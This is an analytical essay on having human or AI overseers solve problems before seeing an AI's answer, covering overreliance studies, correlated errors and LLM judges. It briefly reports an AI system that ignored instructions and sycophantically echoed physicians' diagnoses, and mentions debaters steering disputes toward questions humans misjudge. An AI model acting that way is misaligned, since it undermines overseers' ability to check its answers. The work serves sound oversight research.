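In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of preventing overreliance on AI. They recruited 199 people online, showed them pictures of meals, and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, but on a quarter of the questions it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient. In the ordinary designs, people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The researchers compared these with three cognitive forcing designs. In one, people answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

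When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people went along with it 64% of the time in the ordinary designs and 48% of the time in the forcing designs. They picked the right ingredient 8% of the time in the ordinary designs and 27% of the time in the forcing designs, and otherwise made a mistake of their own. People who worked without AI picked the right ingredient on 49% of the same questions, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

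These figures combine the three forcing designs, and only one of them made people answer first. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three, which may mean that answering first works no better than a delay, or that the experiment was too small to detect a difference. The result also depends on which part of the task is counted. People had to choose an ingredient to remove and a replacement for it, and for the two choices together, acceptance of the AI's wrong suggestions fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

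Forcing also helped people who said they enjoy mental effort more than it helped the rest. The share who got both choices right despite a wrong suggestion rose from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to about 6% in the second, though the second increase could again be chance. Requiring reviewers to answer before they see the AI's answer doesn't ensure that they think hard.

Some people may accept a wrong answer because rejecting it takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People accepted more wrong figures if they had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. Bonuses for good performance made no consistent difference, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. The study did not vary whether people worked out the figure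 before or after seeing the AI's, but its result suggests that solving first could also help by removing the extra work of rejecting a wrong answer, since the overseer would already have the correct one.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, recorded what people thought before and after they saw an AI's wrong answer. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three crimes and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system gave assessments that fitted the statements in two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group judged each case and then confirmed or modified the AI's assessment. The other group responded to the AI's assessment first and then gave its own judgement.

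In the case that the AI got wrong, 66% of the people who judged before seeing its assessment gave the verdict that the statements supported, compared with 37% of those who judged afterwards. But the people who judged first lost most of this advantage when they saw the AI's assessment. Only 43% of them then gave the correct verdict, compared with 34% of the other group at the same step, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

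Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first accepted the AI's mistake, as did 15 of the 76 who saw the AI's assessment first. Of the other 64 who judged first, 32 gave the correct verdict after seeing the AI's assessment and 32 chose "medium". The wrong assessment seems to have made many people doubt a verdict they had got right, without persuading them of the opposite one. An overseer who had to accept or reject the answer could not have chosen "medium".

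The second experiment had 260 participants, nine cases and clearer witness statements. As before, people judged more accurately if they had not yet seen the AI's mistake, but the advantage disappeared once they saw it. Among those who judged first, 21% accepted at least one of the AI's three wrong assessments, compared with 24% of the others. After seeing the AI's assessments, 31% of those who judged first got all three of those cases right, compared with 30% of the others.

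Agudo and colleagues suggest that a person should judge first, the AI should give a second opinion, and a third party should settle any discrepancy. Their results particularly support using a third party. Two-thirds of the people who judged first recorded a correct verdict in the case that the AI got wrong, and a third party could have used those verdicts even after many of the people who gave them had lost confidence. The third party couldn't simply side with the person, though. In the two cases where the AI was right, only 35% of people judged both correctly before seeing its assessments, compared with 63% of those who judged afterwards. That difference disappeared in the larger experiment.

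These participants may also have been more independent than people who use such systems at work. RisCanvi, for example, predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, and officials there depart from its ratings only 3.2% of the time, according to figures cited by Agudo and colleagues. Many of those ratings may be right, so the high agreement doesn't prove that the officials defer too much. But an official with a long list of prisoners to assess has more reason to accept a rating without scrutiny than a volunteer with three cases to read.

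Among the veterinary radiologists, diagnosing first may have slightly reduced false acceptances. Fogliato and colleagues divided their results by whether the AI was right, using only the findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least, because the correct answers to these are more certain. When the AI was wrong, radiologists who saw its output at once were correct 62% of the time, and those who diagnosed first 66%. Each finding is either present or absent, so the rest of the time they accepted the AI's mistake. The margins of error are wide enough that the true difference could be zero.

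Even advice that improves people's estimates can lead to more wrong decisions. In the pathology study, the AI's help reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points when they had ten seconds. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the proportion of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. Of the 560 estimates made with the AI's help, 29 switched to the correct side of 25% and 38 switched to the wrong side, in each case following the AI. Some of the pathologists would have changed sides anyway, because people rarely give the same estimate twice. Still, an evaluation that reported only the average error would have missed these 38 mistakes.

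### Final accuracy

The table compares people who answered first with people who saw the AI's answer first. Each cell gives their figures in that order, and a dash means the researchers did not report a comparable figure.

| | Agreement with the AI | Wrong AI answers that people accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues, three forcing designs combined | – | 48% v 64% | 57% v 56% |
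| Agudo and colleagues, first experiment | – | 14% v 20% | – |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 65% v 71% of flagged findings | 34% v 38% of findings with the most certain answers | 90% v 91% |
| Everett and colleagues | – | – | 82% v 85% |

People who answered first accepted fewer wrong answers in every study that measured this, but the difference was statistically significant only in the meal experiment. They were not clearly more accurate overall in any study.

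In the meal experiment, people must have lost about as many correct answers when the AI was right as they gained when it was wrong. Their accuracy when it was wrong rose by 19 points, from 8% to 27%. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so this alone should have added nearly 5 points to overall accuracy, but overall accuracy rose by only 1 point. The averages imply that accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%.

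The veterinary radiologists' overall accuracy is hard to interpret because only 7% of the findings were present. Answering "no" to everything would have scored 93%, better than either group of radiologists. Comparing the groups separately for when the AI was right and when it was wrong is more informative. On findings with the most certain answers, radiologists who diagnosed first were 4 points more accurate than the other group when the AI was wrong and 2 points less accurate when it was right (94% versus 96%). With those figures, diagnosing first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong on 6% of all findings.

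If the AI was also right on 94% of these findings, diagnosing first would prevent about 2 false acceptances per 1,000 findings and cause about 19 additional errors where the AI was right. That could be worthwhile if a false acceptance did at least eight times as much harm as one of the additional errors. Small differences between 19 radiologists can't establish that ratio precisely, but when the AI is more accurate than its overseers, an organisation that makes them answer first is accepting some additional errors in exchange for fewer false acceptances.

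One experiment did find better accuracy when people answered first. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, had people predict whether defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested before trial. According to Agudo and colleagues, people who made a prediction before seeing an algorithm's assessment, and could then revise it, were more accurate than those who saw the assessment first or not at all. Fogliato and colleagues describe the gain as marginal and report that a similar earlier experiment by Fogliato found no difference between the two orders. Agudo and colleagues put the accuracy of algorithms that predict crime at about two-thirds, which leaves much more room for people to gain by answering first than there would be with an AI that is right 94% of the time.

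*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of solving a whole problem first. Seventy physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. For each case they gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. One group consulted a customised version of GPT-4 from the start. The other group first completed each case with ordinary references such as medical databases and Google, then showed GPT-4 their answers and could revise them. In both groups, GPT-4 could produce a table that compared the physician's diagnoses with its own and criticised each one.

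Physicians who consulted the AI first scored 85% on average, and those who worked independently before consulting it scored 82%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial could not reliably detect differences smaller than 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, physicians who consulted the AI first scored 8.9% better (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 16%). Working independently first did not improve scores and may have lowered them.

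Comparing their answers with the AI's clearly helped the physicians who worked alone first. They had scored 75% before they saw the AI's answer, and afterwards their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. They were much more willing to revise than the veterinary radiologists, perhaps because the system set out the disagreements and gave reasons, or because the physicians had to choose explicitly whether to revise their answer. This is encouraging for solve-first oversight because it shows that people who commit to an answer do not always stick to it.

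Consulting the AI first probably did no harm in this trial because the AI was better at the task than the physicians. Without a physician, the AI scored 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results section, apparently because one figure is a median and the other an average. Either way, a physician who scored 75% alone could improve a lot by following the AI. The published results don't separate the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong, so they can't show whether working alone first protected physicians from the AI's mistakes.

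A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, as summarised by Recchia and colleagues, covered 106 experiments on people working with AI. People and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI was better, but did better than either alone on tasks where people were better. The meta-analysis does not compare answering before seeing the AI's answer with answering afterwards, but it suggests that an overseer's own answer is most likely to improve accuracy on tasks where the overseer is better than the AI. Where the AI is better, answering first is justified only if it helps the overseer catch the AI's mistakes.

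### Keeping the overseer's answer from the AI

Everett and colleagues also found that the physician's answer can influence the AI's. Physicians who diagnosed first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The system had instructions to disregard those answers and analyse the case independently, but it does not seem to have done so consistently. Among the 29 cases examined from each arm, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases where the physician had gone first, compared with 3% where the AI had. For the recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

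Two competent diagnosticians will often list the same diseases, so overlap alone doesn't prove that the AI copied the physician's list. But shared competence should have produced overlap in both arms. The 3% is puzzlingly low, because those physicians had the AI's list in front of them when they wrote their own. The researchers made this comparison after the trial, on a small sample. They connect the result with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which training on human ratings can encourage.

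If an AI has adapted its answer to the overseer's, their agreement is not evidence that either of them is right. In the price example, a checker who wrote down 94 and showed it to the AI might get 94 back, with a plausible explanation. The AI should therefore answer from the question alone before it sees anything the overseer has written. In most oversight this happens anyway, because the proposed answer exists before the overseer starts work. But the AI could again adapt its answer when an overseer tells it about a disagreement and asks it to reconsider.

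## What agreement and disagreement show

The argument for having overseers solve the problem first assumes that most of the AI's mistakes will make its answer differ from the overseer's, and that the overseer will then usually settle on the right answer. Whether that happens depends on how accurate the overseer is and on whether the overseer and the AI tend to get the same questions wrong.

### When the answers match

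Let *q* be the probability that the AI is right and *p* the probability that the overseer is right. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so the overseer does no worse on the questions that the AI gets wrong. Both are right with probability *pq*, and both are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Two wrong answers need not be the same, so let *c* be the probability that they coincide. Then

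P(AI right | agree) = *pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*c*).

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the overseer 80%. A two-choice question has only one wrong answer, so two wrong answers always match and *c* is 1. Out of 1,000 such questions, the AI and the overseer are both right on 720 and both wrong on 20. When their answers match, the probability that the AI is right therefore rises from 90% to 97.3% (720 out of 740). If wrong answers matched only a tenth of the time, it would rise to 99.7%.

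This is a reason for overseers to compare more than the verdict. An overseer and an AI might both conclude, for different bad reasons, that the shop's price fell, but they are unlikely to both arrive at 96 through different mistakes.

Agreement with a weaker overseer is weaker evidence that the AI is right. If the overseer is right 60% of the time on two-choice questions, agreement raises confidence in the AI's answer only from 90% to 93.1%. If the overseer answers by tossing a coin, confidence stays at 90%.

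### When the answers differ

The AI and the 80% overseer give different answers to 260 of the 1,000 two-choice questions. The AI is right on 180 of these (69%) and the overseer on 80. The AI and the 60% overseer differ on 420, and the AI is right on 360 of these (86%). When the answers differ, the odds that the AI is right equal its overall odds of being right divided by the overseer's, which is 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25 for the 80% overseer. Without other evidence, the overseer is more likely to be right in a disagreement only if they are generally more accurate than the AI.

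An overseer weaker than the AI should therefore re-examine a disputed answer rather than overrule it. This is worth doing because the AI is wrong on 31% of the disputed questions, compared with 10% of all questions. The 80% overseer can find 80 of the AI's 100 mistakes by re-examining only the 260 disputed answers out of 1,000.

But to finish with more correct answers than the AI would have given alone, the 80% overseer must settle more than 69% of the disagreements correctly on the second look, and the 60% overseer more than 86%. These rates are easier to reach than they sound when the overseer can point to something specific. For example, someone who has just worked out that a fifth of 120 is 24 knows more about this question than you would expect from their average score.

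### Mistakes in common

Hard questions tend to be hard for everyone, so errors are rarely independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim, and the same formula works for errors in general. If the error rates are *e*₁ and *e*₂ and the correlation between the errors is *ρ*, both are wrong with probability

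*e*₁*e*₂ + *ρ*√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)).

For error rates of 10% and 20%, this comes to 0.02 + 0.12*ρ*. The table shows what happens on two-choice questions as the correlation rises.

| Correlation between errors | AI right when the answers match | AI's mistakes that cause a disagreement | AI right when the answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.3% | 80% | 69% |
| 0.25 | 93.8% | 50% | 75% |
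| 0.5 | 90.7% | 20% | 86% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the overseer works through all 1,000 problems but exposes only 20 of the AI's 100 mistakes. Agreement is then almost no evidence that the AI is right, and when the two disagree, the mistake is usually the overseer's.

In N-version programming, software engineers have several teams write the same program without consulting one another, then run all the versions and follow the majority. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They ran each program on a million random cases. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times,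 including two cases on which eight failed. Their test statistic implies that independent failures would have coincided only about 126 times.

Students at both universities made some of the same mistakes. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by measuring the angle at one of them. The angle is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and all 37 cases were among the 231. Comparing the two programs probably wouldn't have exposed any of the 37. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor grasp of geometry, since they had already removed ambiguities from the specification after an earlier experiment.

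Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. A repeat with AI agents as the programmers supports the original result. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) obtained 48 working programs from agents built on several companies' models. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Where the task required the smallest circle containing three points, most of the faulty programs used the circle passing through all three, which is too large if the points form an obtuse triangle. This mistake appeared in programs written by different companies' agents and in different programming languages.

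Ron and colleagues also tried every possible majority vote among three programs. Voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but much of the gain came from outvoting a single bad program that accounted for more than half of all failures. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times. Voting removed mistakes that only one program made but kept those that several shared. Comparing an overseer's answer with an AI's likewise misses mistakes that both make.

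### How alike AI systems' errors are

If the overseer is itself an AI model, its errors are likely to resemble those of the AI it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) in effect measured *c*. When two models both got a four-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set of questions, most with ten choices, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

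Errors can be even more concentrated on one tempting wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%.

A high *c* does limited harm if the AI and the overseer rarely err on the same question. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the overseer is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, raising *c* from 33% to 60% lowers the chance that a matching answer is correct only from 99.1% to 98.4%. How often both are wrong at once matters more. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models, some of them small, judge whether claims were true. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

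A common remedy is to use a model from another family, meaning one from a different developer's line, but this helped little in Gorbett and colleagues' study. When they inferred the models' judgements from internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the internal activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share depends on how often each model errs as well as how similar the errors are, so an unrelated but less accurate checker can be worse than a related, more accurate one.

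Adding more models also has a limit, because no vote can produce the right answer to a problem they all get wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models the same 330 maths problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%). A calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. The exact excess is uncertain, because 17 is a small number and a wrong answer key would look the same as a universal mistake. Asking one model the same question many times isn't a reliable check either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) concludes from 265,000 sampled answers that a model's consistency with itself is only sometimes a sign of correctness, and finds that confident errors recur across companies' models more often than chance would produce.

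Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking each model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, and two models that do this share an error. A model that rejects the true claim and accepts the false one still passes, so the test gives only a minimum number of shared errors.

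A human overseer may be less likely than a second AI to share an AI's mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models, while earlier research put the figure among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the correlation between the models may reflect events that nobody could have foreseen. Neither figure measures the correlation between a person's errors and an AI's, which is what an overseer needs to know.

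*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed about 41,000 judgements from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. It looked at questions on which one person and the AI disagreed, and checked the answer of a second person who had seen neither response. The second person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right, but only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong, even though the first person had got those questions right. The AI evidently made its mistakes on questions that people also find hard.

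### Holding on to one's own answer

Exposing a mistake helps only if the overseer then chooses correctly between the two answers, and research on advice suggests that people will favour their own. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this egocentric discounting, which means that people give someone else's answer less weight than its accuracy deserves because they already have their own. They also found that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one, so overseers could be too suspicious of an AI for some time after it makes one glaring mistake.

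In the usual experiment, a person estimates a number, sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final one. Someone who starts at 100, hears 200 and ends at 137 has moved 37% of the way. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that this was the average movement when people had no particular information about the adviser's quality. The average was 32% when the adviser's description suggested poor advice and 48% when it suggested good advice. Moving 50% of the way is sensible when the adviser is about as accurate as oneself, so people treated apparently good advisers roughly as equals. An AI that is clearly better than its overseer should get more weight.

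Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, found that having an opinion of one's own can make people's final estimates less accurate. They asked students to estimate the calories in various foods. One group made an estimate, saw five other people's and then gave a final answer. The other group saw six people's estimates without being told what the food was, so they could not form a view of their own. Final answers were off by an average of 76 calories in the first group and 66 in the second. The first group kept their initial estimates 52.5% of the time. Averaging the six estimates would have given an error of about 55 calories.

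In a second experiment, the students who knew the food did not have to record an estimate before seeing the others', and their average error was still 76, so writing the estimate down does not explain the error. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel attribute it to people knowing the reasons for their own answer but not for anyone else's. A third experiment reversed the solve-first order. Students first made an estimate from the advice alone, then learned what the food was and could revise. Their final error was 66, compared with 78 for students who had known the food from the start.

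This weakens the case for solving first, but the experiments tested a different task. The students were trying to get the most accurate estimate from several honest people who knew about as much as they did. An overseer is trying to find out whether one answer is wrong, and the students who did not know the food could not have noticed a mistake that all six advisers shared. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a chapter on why people discount advice, points out that trusting advice too much can do serious harm outside the laboratory. This matters especially when the adviser is an AI whose reliability is in question.

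Even so, overseers who discount an AI's answers indiscriminately will reject many correct ones. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, people whose own answer conflicted with the AI's switched to its answer 34% of the time when the AI was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, so they could tell the difference, but not well. On these averages, they settled about 52% of the disagreements correctly. Always siding with the AI would have settled about 62% correctly, because the AI was right that often.

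Expertise may not prevent this. Yaniv's *Receiving other people's advice* (2004) reports that more knowledgeable people discounted advice more, and that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their own opinion. It is reasonable for an expert to be sceptical of an implausible figure, but if the expert has misplaced a decimal point, the correct answer will look implausible.

Making people commit to an answer could strengthen the tendency. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel doubt that commitment explains their own results, because their students worked alone at a computer on questions about food, but they accept that the wish to be consistent can be powerful when an opinion is public or when changing it threatens someone's self-image. A doctor whose provisional diagnosis is filed under their name is in that position. The veterinary radiologists who diagnosed first rarely changed their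 answers. Fogliato and colleagues report that when these radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to want a colleague's second opinion than those who had seen its output from the start, although the disagreement should have made them look again. Fogliato and colleagues also cite research in which people regretted reversing a decision more than sticking to it, even though reversals improved the results.

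AI overseers can reject correct answers even though they have no pride to protect. Kim and colleagues had each language model grade others against its own answers. The graders underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked a correct answer wrong whenever their own was mistaken.

### Ways of settling a disagreement

Berger and colleagues propose a rule to replace the overseer's final decision. If a person and the AI agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie by answering without seeing either answer. In all ten datasets, this rule was more accurate than letting the first person decide with the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It was about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, but the gains outweighed this loss because the AI was right on 77% of the questions.

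The table applies the rates from these datasets to the earlier example of 1,000 two-choice questions, in which the AI is right on 900, the overseer is right on 800, and their errors are independent. It is only an illustration, because the rates would differ with a different AI or task. Figures are rounded.

| Which answer stands when they disagree | Wrong AI answers accepted | Correct AI answers rejected | Final answers correct |
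|---|---|---|---|
| Always the AI's | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| Always the overseer's | 20 | 180 | 800 |
| The one the overseer chooses | 36 | 119 | 845 |
| The one a second person gives | 62 | 52 | 885 |
| The correct one, every time | 20 | 0 | 980 |

The second person makes fewer mistakes than the overseer but accepts more of the AI's wrong answers. On these figures, leaving the decision to the overseer is better only if accepting a wrong answer is more than about two and a half times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. Accepting everything the AI proposes gives more correct answers than either arrangement. The argument for solving first assumes that overseers usually settle disagreements correctly, but when the AI is this accurate, they need to do so more reliably than these people did.

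In training, however, the verdicts matter and not the final answers. The advantage that feedback gives to correct answers is 1 minus the sum of the false acceptance and false rejection rates. In this example, it is 0.32 when a second person decides, 0.51 when the overseer decides, and 0.6 when the overseer's own answer always stands. An overseer who is too inaccurate to make the final decision about a patient's treatment could therefore still give useful training feedback by marking strictly against their own answers, but only if their errors are random and not systematic.

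Berger and colleagues simulated the second person by recombining answers that people had already given, so nobody knew they were breaking a tie. The arrangement beat ordinary AI advice by 5.6 to 17 points when the tie-breaker came from the most accurate third of participants, depending on how good the first person was, but did slightly worse than advice when the tie-breaker came from the least accurate third. Since people and the AI disagreed on only about a third of the questions, an organisation could reserve its most accurate people for those.

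A third party could instead read both answers, with their reasons but without knowing which is the AI's. Like hiding the answers, this would prevent deference to a machine or a senior colleague, but it would also let the third party use an argument they couldn't be expected to think of themselves. However, the AI's prose style could reveal which answer it wrote, and the third party might prefer an answer only because it is longer or smoother.

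If people discount advice because they can't see the reasons for it, the overseer and the AI could exchange reasons. Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* presents argument as a way to avoid egocentric discounting, because a listener can judge a reason without trusting the speaker. The physicians who received an AI-written comparison of their diagnoses with the AI's revised their answers, mostly for the better. But reasons don't reliably help. In Berger and colleagues' data, expert dermatologists did no better with an AI's explanation than with its advice alone. The blind tie-breaker was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons and less accurate in three. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task on which people were right only 51% of the time.

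When an overseer and an AI disagree, exchanging reasons is easier for the AI, which can write a fluent defence of a wrong answer in seconds. It can also give in to the overseer when it should not. It helps if each side writes out its working before seeing the other's, so that neither can tailor its reasons to the dispute. They can then look for the step where their working differs.

In the price example, the overseer and the AI agree that the price starts at 100 and rises to 120. The overseer then subtracts 24, while the AI subtracts 20. They no longer need to argue about whether percentage changes cancel, because they disagree only about what a fifth of 120 is, which anyone can check. Finding the step where they differ lets the overseer defend a correct answer or discover their own mistake without deferring to anyone.

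Comparing the working can also expose errors that don't show in the final answers. Each interceptor program produced 241 results, only one of which was the decision to launch. Two programs could reach the same decision but differ on one of the conditions behind it, and Knight and Leveson counted a discrepancy in any of the 241 results as a failure.

Some proposals for overseeing very capable AI systems extend this idea to problems too long for a person to check in full. A post by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes debate between AI systems as a way to skip most of a long argument and put only selected questions to a person. It identifies systematic human error as a weak point because, even if people are rarely wrong about the questions they normally meet, debaters might steer the dispute towards unusual questions that people get wrong. Similarly, on a small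 scale, an overseer who believes that a fifth of 120 is 20 could find the disputed step and still misjudge it.

Other disagreements have no single disputed step. Two doctors may weigh the same symptoms differently, or an overseer and an AI may use methods that share no steps, so only their answers can be compared. Trying a third method may help, or resolving the disagreement may require new evidence, such as another blood test.

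Leaving a disagreement unsettled is sometimes safe. Knight and Leveson describe a railway control system in Gothenburg that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement between two programs disconnected the system that controlled the slats and flaps, and backup procedures allowed the aircraft to land. An organisation can likewise withhold a disputed AI answer if the decision can wait. A shop can delay printing a price until someone has checked it, but a doctor treating an emergency may have to choose between the answers.

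## AI judges that solve the problem first

Developers can make AI judges solve the problem first more strictly than they can make people do so, because an AI judge can start again with only the question in front of it, while a person can't forget at will an answer they have read. But telling a judge to solve the problem first does not hide the answer from it, so developers can easily think they have enforced this when they haven't.

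### How a language model grades an answer

To use a language model as a judge, a developer sends it a prompt with instructions, the question and the proposed answer, and asks it to end with a verdict in a fixed format that a program can read. The judge usually writes some reasoning before the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) explains that a judge can score a single answer or pick the better of two. In either case, the prompt can include a reference answer, which is a solution for the judge to compare the proposed answers with.

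The model computes each new word from its context, which is all the text it has received or written so far. Suppose the prompt contains the claim that the shop's price is unchanged because the two changes cancel, and an instruction to solve the problem before grading. That argument can influence every line of the judge's solution because it is already in the context. The AI that read physicians' diagnoses and then listed them may have been influenced in the same way.

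Solve-first grading needs two separate runs of the model. In the first run, the model receives only the question and writes a solution, which a program stores. In the second run, the model receives the question, the stored solution and the proposed answer, and decides whether the proposed answer is correct. The stored solution is called a self-generated reference. Because it is stored before the model sees the proposed answer, the model can't base it on that answer or revise it later to fit.

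The judge can still ignore the stored solution in the second run, just as a person can cross out their own answer. If the answers are short, such as a number or an option letter, a program can compare them instead, so the judge can't revise its answer.

### Ten maths questions

Zheng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 sometimes approved wrong answers to simple maths problems that it could solve when asked separately. To measure this, they had GPT-4 compare two weaker models' answers to ten maths questions. GPT-4 graded each pair of answers twice, once in each order, for a total of 20 gradings. The researchers counted a grading as a failure if GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct.

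When GPT-4 graded answers with an ordinary prompt, it failed 14 times out of 20 (70%). When the prompt also told it to solve the problem before grading, it failed 6 times (30%). When it solved the problem in a separate run and then received its own solution as a reference, it failed 3 times (15%). Zheng and colleagues report that when GPT-4 solved problems with the answers in view, it often made exactly the same mistake as the answer it was grading.

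The sample is very small, and effectively even smaller because two gradings of the same pair of answers are not independent. The fall from 14 failures to 3 is probably too large to be luck. The fall from 6 to 3 could easily be luck, since a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 45% of the time even if all the gradings were independent. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that judges grade better when they solve the problem, but weak evidence that they need to solve it without seeing the answer. It also counted only false acceptances, so we don't know from it whether GPT-4 began to reject correct answers.

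### Solving the problem and still approving a wrong answer

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, compares the two ways of solving. It tested 11 judge models from Google, Meta and Mistral on 21 tasks, including maths word problems, exam questions in 14 subjects and comparisons of chatbot replies. Three other models, mostly weaker than the judges, answered 100 questions from each task. Each judge also answered every question itself, so the researchers knew which questions it could solve.

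The ordinary prompt in this study already told judges to solve the problem independently before grading, but it also included the proposed answer. Judges still approved too many answers. On the exam questions, taken from the multiple-choice test MMLU Pro, each judge's approval rate was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share of answers that were correct.

Lack of knowledge explains only some of the judges' errors. Lin and colleagues looked separately at wrong answers to exam questions that the judge had solved correctly on its own. They measured performance with F1 scores, which combine the share of wrong answers that a judge catches with the share of its rejections that are right. The judges scored between 0.46 and 0.75 on these answers, and between 0.78 and 0.97 when they were given their own earlier answers as references.

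These scores overstate the share of wrong answers the judges caught. In a set that contains only wrong answers, every rejection is right, so a judge that catches a share *r* of them has an F1 score of 2*r* / (1 + *r*). If Lin and colleagues calculated F1 in the usual way, the judges caught between 30% and 60% of the wrong answers when they solved the problem with the answer in view, and between 64% and 94% when they had their stored answers. Judges often approved a wrong answer even when they had the correct one.

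The study also measured how closely a judge's grading depended on its ability to solve the problem. For each question, the researchers recorded whether the judge solved it (*G*), whether it graded the proposed answer correctly (*J*) and whether the proposed answer was right (*A*). A simple correlation between *G* and *J* would be misleading. On easy questions, both the judge and the other model tend to be right, so a judge that approves nearly everything will grade well without using what it knows. To remove the influence of *A*, the researchers used a partial correlation:

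(*r*(*G*,*J*) − *r*(*G*,*A*) *r*(*J*,*A*)) / √((1 − *r*(*G*,*A*)²)(1 − *r*(*J*,*A*)²)).

The main results cover 33 combinations of a judge and a set of questions. When judges solved the problem with the answer in view, this correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of the combinations and never above 0.5. With stored answers, it was about 0.35 higher on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 combinations.

A higher correlation helps a developer choose a judge, because the developer can test how well a model answers the questions and use that to predict how well it will grade. But a higher correlation does not necessarily mean better grading. Suppose a judge answers two-choice questions and then approves only the answers that match its own. It grades correctly exactly when it has solved the question, so the correlation is 1. If it solves only 40% of the questions, it also grades only 40% of the answers correctly,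 less than the 50% expected from guessing.

On MMLU Pro, stored answers improved overall grading only for judges that could solve more than about half of the questions. Suppose a judge solves a share *s* of the questions, and a stored answer improves its grading by *g* on those questions and worsens it by *h* on the rest. Its overall grading improves if *sg* is greater than (1 − *s*)*h*, which means that *s* must exceed *h* / (*g* + *h*). A threshold of one half implies that a correct stored answer helps about as much as a wrong one hurts. Lin and colleagues warn that the threshold will differ between sets of questions. On a task where wrong stored answers do more harm, the judge would have to solve a larger share of the questions before its own answers improved its grading.

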